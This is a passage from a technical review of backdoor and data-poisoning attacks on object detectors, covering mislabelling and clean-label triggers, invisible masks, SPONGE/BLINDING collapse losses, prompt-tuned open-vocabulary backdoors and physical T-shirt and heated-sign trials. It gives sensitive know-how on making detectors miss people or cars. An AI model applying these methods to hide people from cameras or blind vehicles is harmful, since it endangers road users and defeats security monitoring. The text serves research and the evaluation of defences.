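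Some of these figures rest on lenient definitions of success. A relabelling counts as a success if a box of the chosen class overlaps the object, even if the true label is still there. A generation attack succeeds if the image has more boxes with the trigger than without it, so one extra box anywhere is enough. The relabelling tests used only five classes (person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike), leaving most of the 6,324 effects untested. Lu and colleagues admit that the backdoor sometimes makes the detector miss objects that the attack should not affect, especially when the attacker targets a common class such as "person".

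The trigger is a bigger limitation for driving and surveillance. It is a faint change to every pixel, so no one can wear it or stick it on a sign. The attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the detector, and someone who can do that may have simpler ways to hide a pedestrian. Dunnett and colleagues say that Lu and colleagues do not explain how an attacker would deploy it.

### What mAP and ASR conceal

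In January 2026 Dunnett and colleagues re-tested several of these attacks and argued that the usual metrics, mAP and ASR, had made the attacks look more effective than they were.

mAP can mislead in either direction. When an attack hides one class, mAP barely registers it. In the COCO experiment of Chan and colleagues, 80% of the people vanished from Faster R-CNN's output and the average precision for "person" fell from 56.8 to 11.2. The mAP over all 80 classes went from 36.9 to 36.1. An evaluator who looked only at mAP would have missed the attack even with the trigger in every image that contained a person.

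mAP can exaggerate the success of an attack that is supposed to hide every class. When Dunnett and colleagues trained FCOS with the method of Luo and colleagues, the detector missed only 29% of the triggered objects, but its mAP on triggered images was 4.9. It found the other objects but surrounded them with duplicates and "phantom" boxes, probably because the training annotations contained boxes of zero size. These false detections lowered precision and therefore mAP. Suppose a detector finds seven objects out of ten, but for each correct box it also reports nine false ones with higher scores. Its recall reaches 70% at a precision of 10%, so its average precision is only about 0.07.

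| Detector | Luo and colleagues' attack: mAP on triggered images | Luo and colleagues' attack: share of objects missed | BadDet+: mAP on triggered images | BadDet+: share of objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.9 | 29% | 0.3 | 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44% | 0.1 | 98% |
| DINO | 0.2 | 98% | 0.9 | 98% |

The complaint about ASR is that, for misclassification, it counts an attack as a success even if the detector also reports the true class. An attack has replaced a label only if the detector reports the target class and not the true class. The TDR can be used to estimate the share of objects whose labels were replaced, which must lie between ASR − TDR and 100% − TDR. These limits nearly coincide when the ASR is close to 100%.

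In the re-test on COCO, the regional misclassification attack of Chan and colleagues had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% on all three detectors, but it changed the label of only about 24% of objects with FCOS, 41% with DINO and 55% with Faster R-CNN.

Chan and colleagues also scored their triggered images against the true labels, which should give a very low mAP if the detector no longer predicts those labels. For the global attack on YOLOv3, the mAP on VOC was 54.1, compared with 73.2 on clean images. That is too high if the true labels had gone. The detector relabelled 75.7% of the objects as people, so it should have found at most about a quarter of them under their true class, and average precision can't exceed recall. Many true labels must have survived, though perhaps with scores too low for a user to see.

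For the regional attack on COCO, the same check supports Chan and colleagues' result. Faster R-CNN's mAP against the true labels fell from 36.1 on clean images to 5.3, which suggests that few true labels remained. In the re-test, Dunnett and colleagues put a smaller trigger on only one object per poisoned image, whereas Chan and colleagues had put a trigger on every object other than a person. The re-test's TDR of 45% for Faster R-CNN may therefore overstate how often the original attack left the true label in place.

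### The re-test on COCO

Dunnett and colleagues also tested one object at a time. For each eligible object, they made a separate copy of the test image in which only that object had the trigger. Chan and colleagues had put triggers on all the people in an image at once, so a trigger on one person could have helped to hide another. Testing one object at a time is also closer to conditions on a street, where one pedestrian in a crowd might wear the trigger.

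The BadDet+ paper compared older attacks with its own, which adds a penalty during training. It tested the attack of Luo and colleagues both in its original form, which shrinks the boxes to nothing, and in a version that deletes them. An object counts as having disappeared if the detector no longer finds it under its true class, even if it still detects the object under a wrong one.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
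|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor: clean mAP | 39.2 | 37.0 | 50.4 |
| **Misclassification: ASR / TDR / clean mAP** | | | |
| Chan and colleagues | 99.5% / 75.9% / 36.1 | 99.5% / 44.7% / 35.0 | 99.3% / 58.3% / 46.1 |
| BadDet+ | 99.3% / 2.8% / 38.2 | 99.5% / 3.2% / 36.2 | 97.3% / 1.5% / 44.7 |
| **Disappearance: ASR / clean mAP** | | | |
| Luo and colleagues | 28.7% / 37.6 | 44.4% / 20.4 | 97.9% / 41.6 |
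| The same, with boxes deleted | 35.1% / 37.3 | 39.7% / 36.6 | 97.4% / 38.0 |
| BadDet+ | 97.0% / 38.0 | 98.5% / 36.1 | 97.6% / 44.4 |

Dunnett and colleagues give the lowest disappearance rate for BadDet+ as 96.46% in their text, but the lowest in their table is 96.95%, for FCOS. In the misclassification test, BadDet+ replaced the label on 96% or 97% of objects. The ASR and TDR stayed stable up to an IoU threshold of 0.8, so these results hardly depend on how strictly one defines a match.

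The attack of Luo and colleagues worked well only on DINO. On Faster R-CNN, it also cut the detector's clean mAP from 37.0 to 20.4. Deleting the boxes instead of shrinking them to zero size brought the mAP back to 36.6 with almost the same ASR, so the zero-size boxes caused most of the drop. Luo and colleagues had seen almost no loss on clean images with the same type of detector. The difference may come from the poisoning rate. Dunnett and colleagues report that the original work used 25%, but Luo and colleagues used 5%. If the re-test used 25%, it put five times as many zero-size boxes into the training data.

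### Whether more poison is enough

An attacker who can supply data but not control training might try to compensate by poisoning more images. Dunnett and colleagues tested this on traffic-sign photographs, raising the poisoning rate as high as 100%. Higher rates increased the ASR of Luo and colleagues' attack but lowered accuracy on clean images, and the attack did not match BadDet+ at any poisoning rate. Luo and colleagues had found the same trade-off on COCO.

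Raising the poisoning rate made the misclassification attack of Chan and colleagues more effective on some detectors. DINO and YOLOv5 largely stopped predicting the true labels once the rate passed 50%. FCOS and Faster R-CNN still predicted some of them even at 100%, so the lower rate in the COCO re-test can't be the only reason for the double labels there. BadDet+ improved steadily up to a rate of about 30% and did best between 30% and 75%.

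The poisoning rates are not directly comparable between attacks. For BadDet+ and the attack of Chan and colleagues, a rate of 50% means that half the images contain one triggered object each. For the attack of Luo and colleagues, it means that half the eligible objects are triggered, and one image can contain several.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks need control of training because poisoned data alone is not enough. Their own results for DINO do not fit this well, since poisoned data alone made 98% of triggered objects disappear. It lowered clean mAP by about 9 points, compared with 6 for BadDet+. *ODPure* also reports an ASR of 99.9% for hiding people from YOLOv5 on COCO with poisoned data and ordinary training. The conclusion holds better for an attacker who wants to hide objects of every class and does not know which detector the victim will train. To hide only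 people, poisoned data can be enough on some detectors.

### From stamped images to cameras

Pasting triggers into COCO and VOC images lets researchers test thousands of objects with and without the trigger while changing nothing else. They can also show the same trigger to a clean detector to check that the trigger does not simply cover the object up. These tests provide good evidence that a detector can learn the hidden rule, and they allow a fair comparison between attacks. They provide weaker evidence that a trigger would work in the street, where the attacker has little control over its size and position in the image.

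Chan and colleagues had tested random trigger positions, although Dunnett and colleagues write that all earlier attacks had tested only one fixed position. Random positions made little difference. On Faster R-CNN, the ASR was 88% for regional misclassification, 59% for global misclassification and 68% for disappearance, all within three percentage points of the original results. But Chan and colleagues had randomised the position in the training images as well as in the test images.

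*DETOUR* shows that a backdoor trained with the trigger in one position is much less effective when the trigger appears elsewhere. The experiments used DETR, a transformer detector, and a patch that was always in the top left corner during training. With the patch in that corner at test time, the ASR was between 85% and 100% for six different effects. Averaged over positions across the whole image, it fell to between 4% and 58%, with the disappearance attack on all classes dropping from 97% to 16%. The attack proposed in the paper instead uses photographs of a mug from many angles, pasted in at random sizes and positions during training. Its ASR averaged over positions was between 79% and nearly 100%.

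Trigger size has a similar effect. In another *DETOUR* test, a backdoor trained with a patch 50 pixels wide had an ASR of 87% at that size, about 70% when the patch was twice as wide and less than 10% when it was 10 pixels wide. Such a backdoor might not work on a car approaching a roadside trigger until the car was close. Dunnett and colleagues found the same sensitivity in an attack that leaves the annotations correct. When they scaled the trigger to the object instead of keeping one size, the attack's ASR on Faster R-CNN fell from 62% to 38%. Training with random trigger sizes removed the difference.

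The COCO results for BadDet+ only partly answer this question. The trigger was always in the centre of the object's box, and its width was a tenth of the object's shorter side. Dunnett and colleagues left out objects that would have needed a trigger smaller than 4 pixels. This excluded any object whose shorter side was under 40 pixels, as can easily be the case for a distant pedestrian.

A pasted trigger also never passes through a camera, so it has nearly the same pixels every time, while a printed sticker's appearance changes with the light, the angle, the printer's colours and anything that partly covers it. COCO and VOC consist of separate everyday photographs, so tests on them cannot show whether a detector would miss a person for one video frame or for several seconds. Luo and colleagues ran a small physical test in which they printed their patch, stuck it on objects such as a pair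 of scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed the objects with an iPhone. The detector missed the objects in the examples they show, but they do not report a success rate.

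## Benchmark experiments with correct labels, hidden triggers and whole-scene failure

If an attacker deletes a person's annotation, anyone who compares the image with its annotations can notice that the person has no box. Clean-label poisoning avoids this mismatch, but the attacker has to teach the detector the hidden rule using only correctly annotated examples.

### Triggers that mean "background"

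In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) scatter five small patches of noise over the background of each poisoned image, outside every annotated box. The annotations stay correct because a patch of noise is not an object.

A YOLO detector gives each candidate box an objectness score *C*. For boxes that match no object, the training loss includes

$$\lambda_{\text{noobj}}\sum (C-\hat{C})^2, \qquad \hat{C}=0$$

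so training pushes their scores towards zero. Every noise patch lies among such boxes. The detector can therefore learn that the patch is a reliable sign of background, and nothing in the training set contradicts this. Faster R-CNN can learn the same rule in its region proposal network. When the attacker later puts the patch on a person, the objectness score there drops and the person disappears. Since the rule involves no class, it works on objects of any kind.

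The generation attack uses the opposite association. Cheng and colleagues put the patch in the centre of every hair dryer in COCO, and the trained detectors then reported hair dryers at 92% to 99% of the patches placed on an empty background, depending on the detector. Because hair dryers are rare in COCO, this meant altering only 0.16% of the images, or about 190 out of 118,000. The other target classes they tried, toasters and scissors, are also household objects, so we can't infer from these results how many images an attacker would need to alter to make a car detect pedestrians who aren't there.

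Cheng and colleagues' headline success rate for disappearance attacks, more than 92% with 5% of the images poisoned, is for YOLOv3 alone. It fell to 44% when they poisoned 1%. YOLOv8 missed 86% of triggered objects at a poisoning rate of 10%. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, they poisoned every training image, which someone contributing a batch of photographs to a larger dataset couldn't do, and the detectors still missed only 77% and 51% of triggered objects. The way Faster R-CNN samples its background examples may partly explain why the attack worked less well on it.

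The backdoors lowered clean mAP by less than one point, and a detector without a backdoor missed at most 7% of the triggered objects. The backdoored YOLO detector, trained on COCO, also missed 97.5% of triggered objects in BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, although the trigger was again pasted in. An audit of the annotations would find nothing wrong, but anyone who opens the images can easily see the five squares of noise. Blending the patches in at half strength made them less obvious and hardly weakened the attack.

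### The same attack with triggers of realistic size

Cheng and colleagues tested only objects at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger patch, so that the patch would not simply cover the object. With a 30-pixel patch, objects had to be at least 150 pixels wide and tall, which rules out most distant pedestrians. The patch was the same size in training and testing.

Dunnett and colleagues found that this attack weakened when they scaled the trigger to the object. The table shows the share of triggered COCO objects that each of their three detectors missed.

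| Triggers in training | Triggers in testing | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size | The same size | 56% | 62% | 51% |
| One size | Scaled to the object | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| Random sizes | Scaled to the object | 55% | 62% | 80% |

Scaling the trigger lowered the success rate by between 19 and 24 percentage points. It can't explain the whole gap between 92% and 38%, because the 92% is for YOLOv3, which Dunnett and colleagues did not test on COCO. Faster R-CNN, the only detector in both studies, missed 77% of triggered objects in the original tests and 62% in the re-test with triggers of one size. The studies also used different triggers (noise in one, a blue square in the other) and different training procedures.

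An attacker can fix the problem with size by scattering patches of many sizes, which requires no more access than before. On DINO this raised the success rate to 80% but lowered clean mAP by 12 points, and a user would probably reject such a detector. FCOS and Faster R-CNN lost two to four points, but they still detected nearly half of the triggered objects.

### Invisible triggers

Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, hides the trigger instead of the change to the annotations. The attacker controls training and deletes, relabels or adds boxes as in the attacks of Chan and colleagues. A small network looks at the image and produces a faint pattern, which a mask confines to one object:

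$$T(x) = x + \mu(o)\odot g(x), \qquad |g(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the image and *g*(*x*) the pattern. The mask *μ*(*o*) is 1 inside the chosen box *o* and 0 elsewhere. The limit *ε* on the change to any pixel was 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits are about 5 and about 2.5 of the 255 steps between black and white. Lu and colleagues' AnywhereDoor, which covers the whole image with a faint pattern, selects the objects to attack by class, whereas Shin's mask can select a single object.

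When objects overlap, the detector can get contradictory training examples of what the trigger pattern means. If a triggered person stands in front of a bicycle, for instance, part of the pattern also falls inside the bicycle's box. Shin therefore poisons every box that overlaps the first one, then every box that overlaps those, and so on, so that no training example shows one person in a tight group vanishing while the others stay.

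On VOC, the three detectors missed 98.3% to 99.9% of triggered objects in the disappearance attack and misclassified 95% to 97% in the misclassification attack. The backdoors lowered clean mAP by at most 1.2 points. The generation attack was the least successful of the three, at 87% to 95%, although it is usually the easiest with a stamped trigger. This is probably because the invented box had to match a faint patch of random width and height, while Chan and colleagues always used a box of one size.

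An invisible trigger hides the attack from people who look at the images. A guard watching surveillance video would see nothing unusual on the intruder, but invisibility helps less in a car, where nobody watches the frames. In both settings, the attacker has to alter each frame before it reaches the detector, as with AnywhereDoor, and must also know where the object is in that frame because of the mask.

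Printing the pattern on a shirt or a sign is unlikely to work. *DETOUR* notes that cameras have difficulty capturing very small changes, and one of Shin's tests also supports this view. Shin applied a defence that disturbs an image and checks how certain the detector's predictions remain. The defence could not tell triggered images from clean ones, which Shin had expected, reasoning that the disturbance would weaken the trigger. Cameras and video compression also disturb images, so they may weaken the trigger too, but all of Shin's tests were digital.

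In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise that uses two triggers. They poison the training images with an invisible pattern, so that someone who inspects the data finds nothing. A second network then produces a visible pattern that activates the same backdoor and that a camera is more likely to pick up. On COCO images, each pattern reduced the mAP of the tested YOLO detectors by at least 70%.

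### SPONGE and BLINDING

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang and colleagues also leave every annotation correct, but their attack requires control of the whole training process. They stamp a trigger on 10% of the training images and train the detector with the ordinary loss on clean images plus an attack loss on triggered ones.

The two goals conflict because one rewards good detections and the other rewards bad ones. Weighting the two losses poorly would let one goal dominate. At each step, Zhang and colleagues therefore compute both gradients and choose the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. A small descent step along this combined gradient reduces both losses, unless the weighted gradients cancel.

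They designed two attack losses. SPONGE fills the image with false detections:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPONGE}} = -0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}$$

The first term, L<sub>obj</sub>, adds up the probabilities that each region of the image contains an object. Because of the minus sign, training increases this sum, so patches of road and sky become candidate objects.

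Many of these candidates would have low class scores, and detectors discard such boxes before NMS, so the second term is meant to raise their scores. The published formula is the average of −log(1 − *b*), where *b* is a box's class score. This expression equals 2.3 for a score of 0.9 and 0.1 for a score of 0.1, so minimising it would lower the scores. The sign is probably a misprint, since removing the term made the attack weaker.

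The third term makes the boxes smaller, so more of them survive NMS. It squares the share of the image that each box covers. A box that covers a quarter of the image adds 0.0625, and halving its width reduces this to about 0.016.

BLINDING does the reverse and hides everything in view. Its first term lowers the sum of the object probabilities, which pushes every region towards background. A second term increases the entropy of the class predictions, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With COCO's 80 classes, an even spread gives each class 1.25%, far below any usual cut-off, so the detector should discard any object that the first term leaves in place.

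### How much accuracy the detectors lose

Each triggered test image contained one randomly placed trigger, an eighth of the image's width and an eighth of its height. The table lists mAP on clean images, then on triggered images.

| Detector and dataset | No backdoor | SPONGE | BLINDING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.4 / 33.2 | 35.8 / 0.4 | 36.0 / 6.6 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 35.3 / 32.6 | 34.5 / 2.1 | 34.1 / 8.5 |
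| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 / 46.6 | 47.9 / 0.6 | 48.2 / 11.1 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 52.7 / 50.3 | 50.4 / 3.6 | 50.1 / 13.5 |

A single trigger ruined the detector's output for the whole image, while the backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by one to three points. Zhang and colleagues also report that older attacks lowered mAP on images with triggers much less. That comparison favours their method, because an attack that affects only the object next to the trigger has little effect on an average over all the objects in a scene.

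The results include no success rate per object, and mAP alone does not show what happened to the real objects. With SPONGE, the correct boxes may still be present among many false ones. With BLINDING, YOLOv5 kept an mAP of 28.4 at an IoU of 0.5 on triggered VOC images, so it must still have found at least 28% of the objects, averaged over classes, though perhaps with very low scores.

Wang and colleagues later trained their own models with both attacks, using the same two types of detector. They kept 18 models for each combination of attack, detector and dataset, all with an mAP above 60 on clean images and below 5 on triggered ones (at an IoU of 0.5). Their work shows that other researchers can reproduce the attacks, but not how often an attempt succeeds, because they discarded the failures. They built the models to test backdoor scanners, and a scanner that searches for a trigger did no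 better than chance on them.

### How much time they lose

An attacker can slow a detector down without a backdoor. Before SPONGE, *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) overloaded NMS by adding a pattern to the images seen by a normally trained detector. The pattern creates "phantom" objects but preserves the real detections so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer. SPONGE builds the weakness into the model and does not preserve the real detections.

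Zhang and colleagues put the delay at seven to ten times the normal processing time, averaged over a processor and two graphics cards. The slow processor dominates that average. On the faster graphics card, an RTX 4090, YOLOv5's processing time per COCO image rose from 5.1 to 114 milliseconds, 22 times as long. Faster R-CNN's rose from 77 to 754 milliseconds on the same card, and from about 2 seconds to 20 on the processor.

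The harm from such a delay depends on the system's deadline. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, argues that the same slowdown can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another, and recommends reporting how many more frames miss their deadline. To keep up with a camera that takes 30 frames per second, a detector must process each frame within 33 milliseconds. YOLOv5 on the RTX 4090 could become six times slower and still meet that deadline, but at 114 milliseconds per frame it handles fewer than nine frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 metres in 114 milliseconds. Faster R-CNN would miss the 33-millisecond deadline even without an attack.

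The number of extra boxes poorly predicts the delay. The survey describes Groundswell, an attack on the input that raised the number of candidate boxes in a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000, while total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. A developer can also limit how many boxes reach NMS, which would contain the delay but could exclude real boxes if the false ones have the highest scores.

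### A basketball as the trigger

Zhang and colleagues also tested triggers in front of a camera, in what they call "secure environments", using YOLOv5 trained on COCO. They varied the viewing angle from 15° to 165° and the distance from 1 to 5 metres, with five positions for each, and recorded 100 consecutive frames per position. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack worked.

| Trigger | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
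|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, by angle | 17% | 67% | 93% | 66% | 15% |
| Real basketball, by angle | 58% | 85% | 92% | 86% | 60% |
| Chessboard, by distance | 54% | 83% | 32% | 5% | 0% |
| Real basketball, by distance | 54% | 96% | 98% | 87% | 41% |

The chessboard worked as well as the ball when seen from the front, but it failed at an angle and at a distance because the detector had learned one fixed arrangement of pixels. The squares look narrow from the side and blur together from far away. A cat picture, a random pattern and a fixed picture of a basketball had the same weakness, and none of the fixed patterns worked in any frame at the farthest position.

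For the real ball, Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint a slightly different basketball into each poisoned training photograph, so the detector had to learn what the balls had in common. Averaged over the five positions, the success rate was 76% when the angle varied and 75% when the distance varied, compared with 48% and 38% for the fixed picture of a ball.

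The test doesn't separate two possible causes of the improvement. The training images were more varied, and a ball, unlike a flat picture, has the same outline from every side. Showing a real ball to the detector trained on the fixed picture would have helped to distinguish these causes. Zhang and colleagues also don't define a successful frame, which matters for an attack that is supposed to disrupt the whole scene.

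Five metres is a realistic distance for a camera above a door but very short for a car, which covers it in 0.36 seconds at 50 km/h. The success rate was already falling at that range. Using an everyday object as the trigger is also risky for the attacker, because anyone with a basketball might set off the backdoor and expose it. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a rare object instead.

### Detectors that find objects named in text

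All the detectors discussed so far have a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes the list as text when it runs. Given the prompt "cat. dog. horse.", it compares regions of the image with the words and reports the regions that match. Grounding DINO and GLIP, two such detectors, learned this from very large collections of images and text. Those collections would be hard for an outsider to poison, so *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) attacks a later step.

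Users often adapt such a model to their own task with a few hundred annotated images. Prompt tuning takes little compute because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a small set of additional vectors, which the model processes together with the image and the text. In Raj and Arora's scenario, the user outsources the tuning to a third party, who trains the vectors both to detect the user's objects and to respond to a trigger. The backdoor is contained in about 200,000 new parameters, so a user who compared the base model with the public release would find no difference.

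The attacker also trains the trigger's pixels, together with the vectors. The trigger sits in the centre of the object. It measures a fifth of the object's width and height for the first ten of 15 training rounds, because a larger trigger is easier to learn, and a tenth for the last five. On a dataset of vehicles, the attack made Grounding DINO label 79% of triggered non-bus vehicles as buses. Tuning only the image-side vectors gave 64%, and tuning only the text-side vectors gave 8%, as one might expect for a trigger that appears in the image.

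Success rates on five other datasets, which included aquarium animals, thermal images and mushrooms, ranged from 75% to 100%. With GLIP, they ranged from 84% to 100% on all six datasets. The adapted detector also outperformed the original on clean images, with mAP on vehicles rising from 61.5 to 64.9. A customer would therefore see an improvement, although tuning only the text side, without a backdoor, raised mAP to 66.8.

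As with older misclassification attacks, the detector often still predicted the true label. On the mushroom images, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, yet mAP against the true labels fell only from 90.2 to 82.3. The attack put triggers on every object outside the target class. If the detector had stopped predicting the true labels of all those objects, only the target class could have contributed to the mAP, which would have been at most 50.

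The disappearance scores can also mislead. Almost every method scored 100%, including text-only tuning on vehicles, where the trigger had no effect on the average precision for buses (78.57 with and without it). Raj and Arora explain that a detector can reach this score by suppressing the class whether or not the trigger is there. They therefore required the trigger to halve the target class's average precision and the detector to beat the original on clean images. Their attack met this standard on five of the six datasets, and average precision for buses fell from 83.5 to 6.8. The attack failed on the aerial drone images, where average precision fell only from 39.8 to 35.2.

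Users can weaken the attack by rewording the text prompt. When Raj and Arora changed "Bus" to "Buses", the misclassification rate fell from 79% to 71%. It fell to 49% with "Omnibus" and to 4% with "A Bus", which lowered clean mAP by only two points. They suspect that the backdoor was tied to the exact wording, and expect that an attacker could get around this defence by training with several versions of each class name.

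## Filmed trials with people in front of cameras

Researchers film people and run the detector on every frame to test whether a backdoor still works when its trigger creases, turns and moves away from the camera. Two teams ran the main trials, most of which involved a single T-shirt.

### One shirt in nineteen videos

The 502 poisoned images in the T-shirt study by Ma and colleagues came from footage of three volunteers, filmed indoors and outdoors. The trigger is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. Correctly annotated images of people wearing the bear on other colours trained the detector to ignore the bear on its own. The researchers later added 50 images in which the light was poor or the wearer was far from the camera.

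They then shot 19 test videos with an iPhone at 60 frames per second, each in one take. None of the wearers had appeared in the training images. In two videos from an underground canteen, only the wearer knew about the experiment. The ASR is the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Setting (number of videos) | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (3) | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
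| Corridor, partly backlit (1) | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera circling the wearer (1) | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open space outdoors (5) | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car-park entrance (3) | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court with over ten people (3) | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Underground canteen (2) | up to 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On clean images, all three detectors scored at most 0.1 points of mAP below models without the backdoor. The same poisoned images had little effect on Faster R-CNN, which is not in the table.

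In the nineteenth video, three people walk down the car-park ramp with their backs to the camera, so the bear is out of sight. The detectors found the wearer almost every time. Ma and colleagues left this video out of their averages because the trigger was not in view, and they seem to have left out parts of other videos for the same reason. In one indoor video the wearer turns a full circle, and they note that the detector found the wearer while the bear was hidden. Yet CenterNet's ASR for that video is 100%, which is possible only if those frames did not count. The figures therefore describe how well the shirt works while the bear is visible, but an intruder who walks past a camera will usually also show it a side or a back.

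Ma and colleagues consider distance and lighting the most important factors because they determine how clearly the camera captures the bear. The best evidence comes from YOLOv3, which missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average before they added the 50 extra images and 98% afterwards. The rate rose to 100% in two of the basketball-court videos, from 58% and 72%, and in one car park video, from 70%. But most videos varied angle, light and distance together, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. The before-and-after comparison also uses the same test videos, and the extra images may have fitted the attack to those scenes.

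The backdoor weakened when Ma and colleagues retrained the CenterNet model, as a user might, to also recognise elephants and stop signs. The average ASR fell from 99% to 79%. The attack still worked in every frame of the four videos shot within two metres of the wearer, so a user who tested only at close range would miss the weakening. The ASR averaged 71% in the other twelve videos and was lowest, at 53%, in one filmed outdoors.

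### The same shirt in later studies

*TransCAB*, by a team that overlaps with that of the first study, uses the same shirt but keeps the annotations correct by hiding the wearer until the training software shrinks the image. The attacker, who only supplies data, starts with a small photograph *T* that shows the wearer, and makes a larger copy *S* in which an editing tool has painted over that person. A computer then searches for the smallest change Δ to the large copy that makes the wearer reappear when software shrinks it:

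$$\min \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition requires every pixel of the shrunken image to be within *ε* of the corresponding pixel in *T*. Small changes are enough because the common linear method of shrinking computes each new pixel from at most four old ones. If it reduces an image to a fifth of its width and height, at least 21 of every 25 original pixels have no effect on the result, so the attacker can leave them unchanged.

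With only 20 poisoned images, the outcome depended heavily on which 20 the attacker used. The researchers trained ten YOLOv4 models on ten random sets and examined two of the models, which missed the wearer in 94% and 59% of frames across 16 videos. The weaker set contained more people with their backs to the camera and covered the filming locations unevenly. *TransCAB* therefore recommends mostly front-facing images spread evenly over the locations, and reports average success rates of 90%, 94% and 91% for three such sets. The 94% rate matches that of the best random set to two decimal places, so it probably comes from the same set, which would leave only two new tests of the rule. The rate in individual videos still ranged from 52% to 100%.

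The attack's success also depends on which detector the user trains and how the user's software shrinks images. Images made for YOLOv4 gave an ASR of only 36% when the user trained CenterNet instead, although poisoning 0.5% of the training set raised the ASR to 98% for both detectors. The attacker must also know what size the software shrinks images to. If the user picks an unusual size, or shrinks each image in two steps with a random size in between, the hidden person does not appear in the shrunken image.

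Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, present the T-shirt work as a large-scale evaluation and release the images and videos. The evaluation uses the same 19 videos as the 2022 study, and its success rates are identical to two decimal places, so it is a fuller account of the first trial, not an independent confirmation.

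The 2025 paper does add tests of when the backdoor should stay inactive. In the video where the wearer walks away from the camera, the detector missed the wearer in 5 of 661 frames. The researchers also bought three other blue shirts with different pictures on them and filmed people wearing them. The detector missed these people in 0.4%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to their training images, which showed the bear on other colours but never another picture on blue. They expect that adding such images would fix the problem. Without that fix, the detector would sometimes miss an innocent passer-by in a blue shirt with a different picture, and an operator who noticed might look for the cause.

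### A printed face and a second team

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) report the only trial of a trigger shirt by a separate team. Their attacker controls the training of a YOLOv5 model and uses a picture of a face as the trigger. For the training set, they pasted the face onto people in COCO images instead of photographing anyone, and labeled those people as background.

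They made two changes to help the backdoor work in the physical world. First, they scaled the pasted face with the person's bounding box, just as a printed face looks smaller from farther away. Second, during training, they computed the change to the trigger's pixels that best restored the correct detection, added it to the image, and trained the detector to miss the person anyway. On COCO images, scaling the trigger gave an ASR of 86%, compared with 20% for the fixed-size method of Chan and colleagues.

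Qian and colleagues then printed the face on a T-shirt and filmed nine videos with a phone, three for each of the conditions below. The table shows the range of miss rates.

| Detector | Corridor | Roof, sunny | Roof, rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 1–5% | 1–4% | 1–3% |
| Backdoor with a fixed-size trigger | 7–22% | 3–5% | 4–6% |
| Backdoor by Qian and colleagues | 41–69% | 36–63% | 61–78% |

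The new method averages 60%, compared with 8% for a fixed-size trigger and 98% in the first T-shirt study. The gap between the two studies is most likely due to the training data. In the first study, Ma and colleagues trained on photographs of the real shirt, with its creases and shadows, while the detector in the second study was trained only on flat pictures pasted onto images of strangers. The first study also excluded frames in which the bear was hidden.

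In a separate test, Qian and colleagues placed 3D models of people in computer-generated scenes and changed one factor at a time. The ASR fell with distance, from 100% at 2 metres to 79% at 12 metres. It also fell with angle, from 100% for a person facing the camera to 75% at 30° and 29% at 60°. All these results are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so each setting probably consisted of only 24 images.

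Ma and colleagues object that the filmed part of this study shows mostly one person at a time and includes no similar shirts in other colours. This is a fair criticism of the study's findings about bystanders, but it does not weaken the comparison between the three detectors, which all processed the same videos. The first T-shirt study includes no comparison with a clean detector on its own footage, although its backdoored detector still detected other people in the same scenes.

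### A heated sign for thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, which makes them useful for driving and surveillance at night. Printed patterns lose most of their detail in a thermal image, so a cartoon bear would be a poor trigger. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, use temperature instead. Their trigger is an ordinary-looking signboard with a remote-controlled electric heater that costs less than $5. The trials resemble the T-shirt studies in method, but the targets are cars instead of people.

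The researchers measured how their camera converts a temperature *T* in degrees Celsius into a brightness *p* between 0 (black) and 255 (white):

$$p = 1.4221\times10^{-4}\,T^4 - 15.476$$

A sign at 26.6 °C therefore has a brightness of about 56 (dark grey), and a sign at 36.8 °C has a brightness of about 245 (nearly white). The sign looks the same to passers-by at both temperatures.

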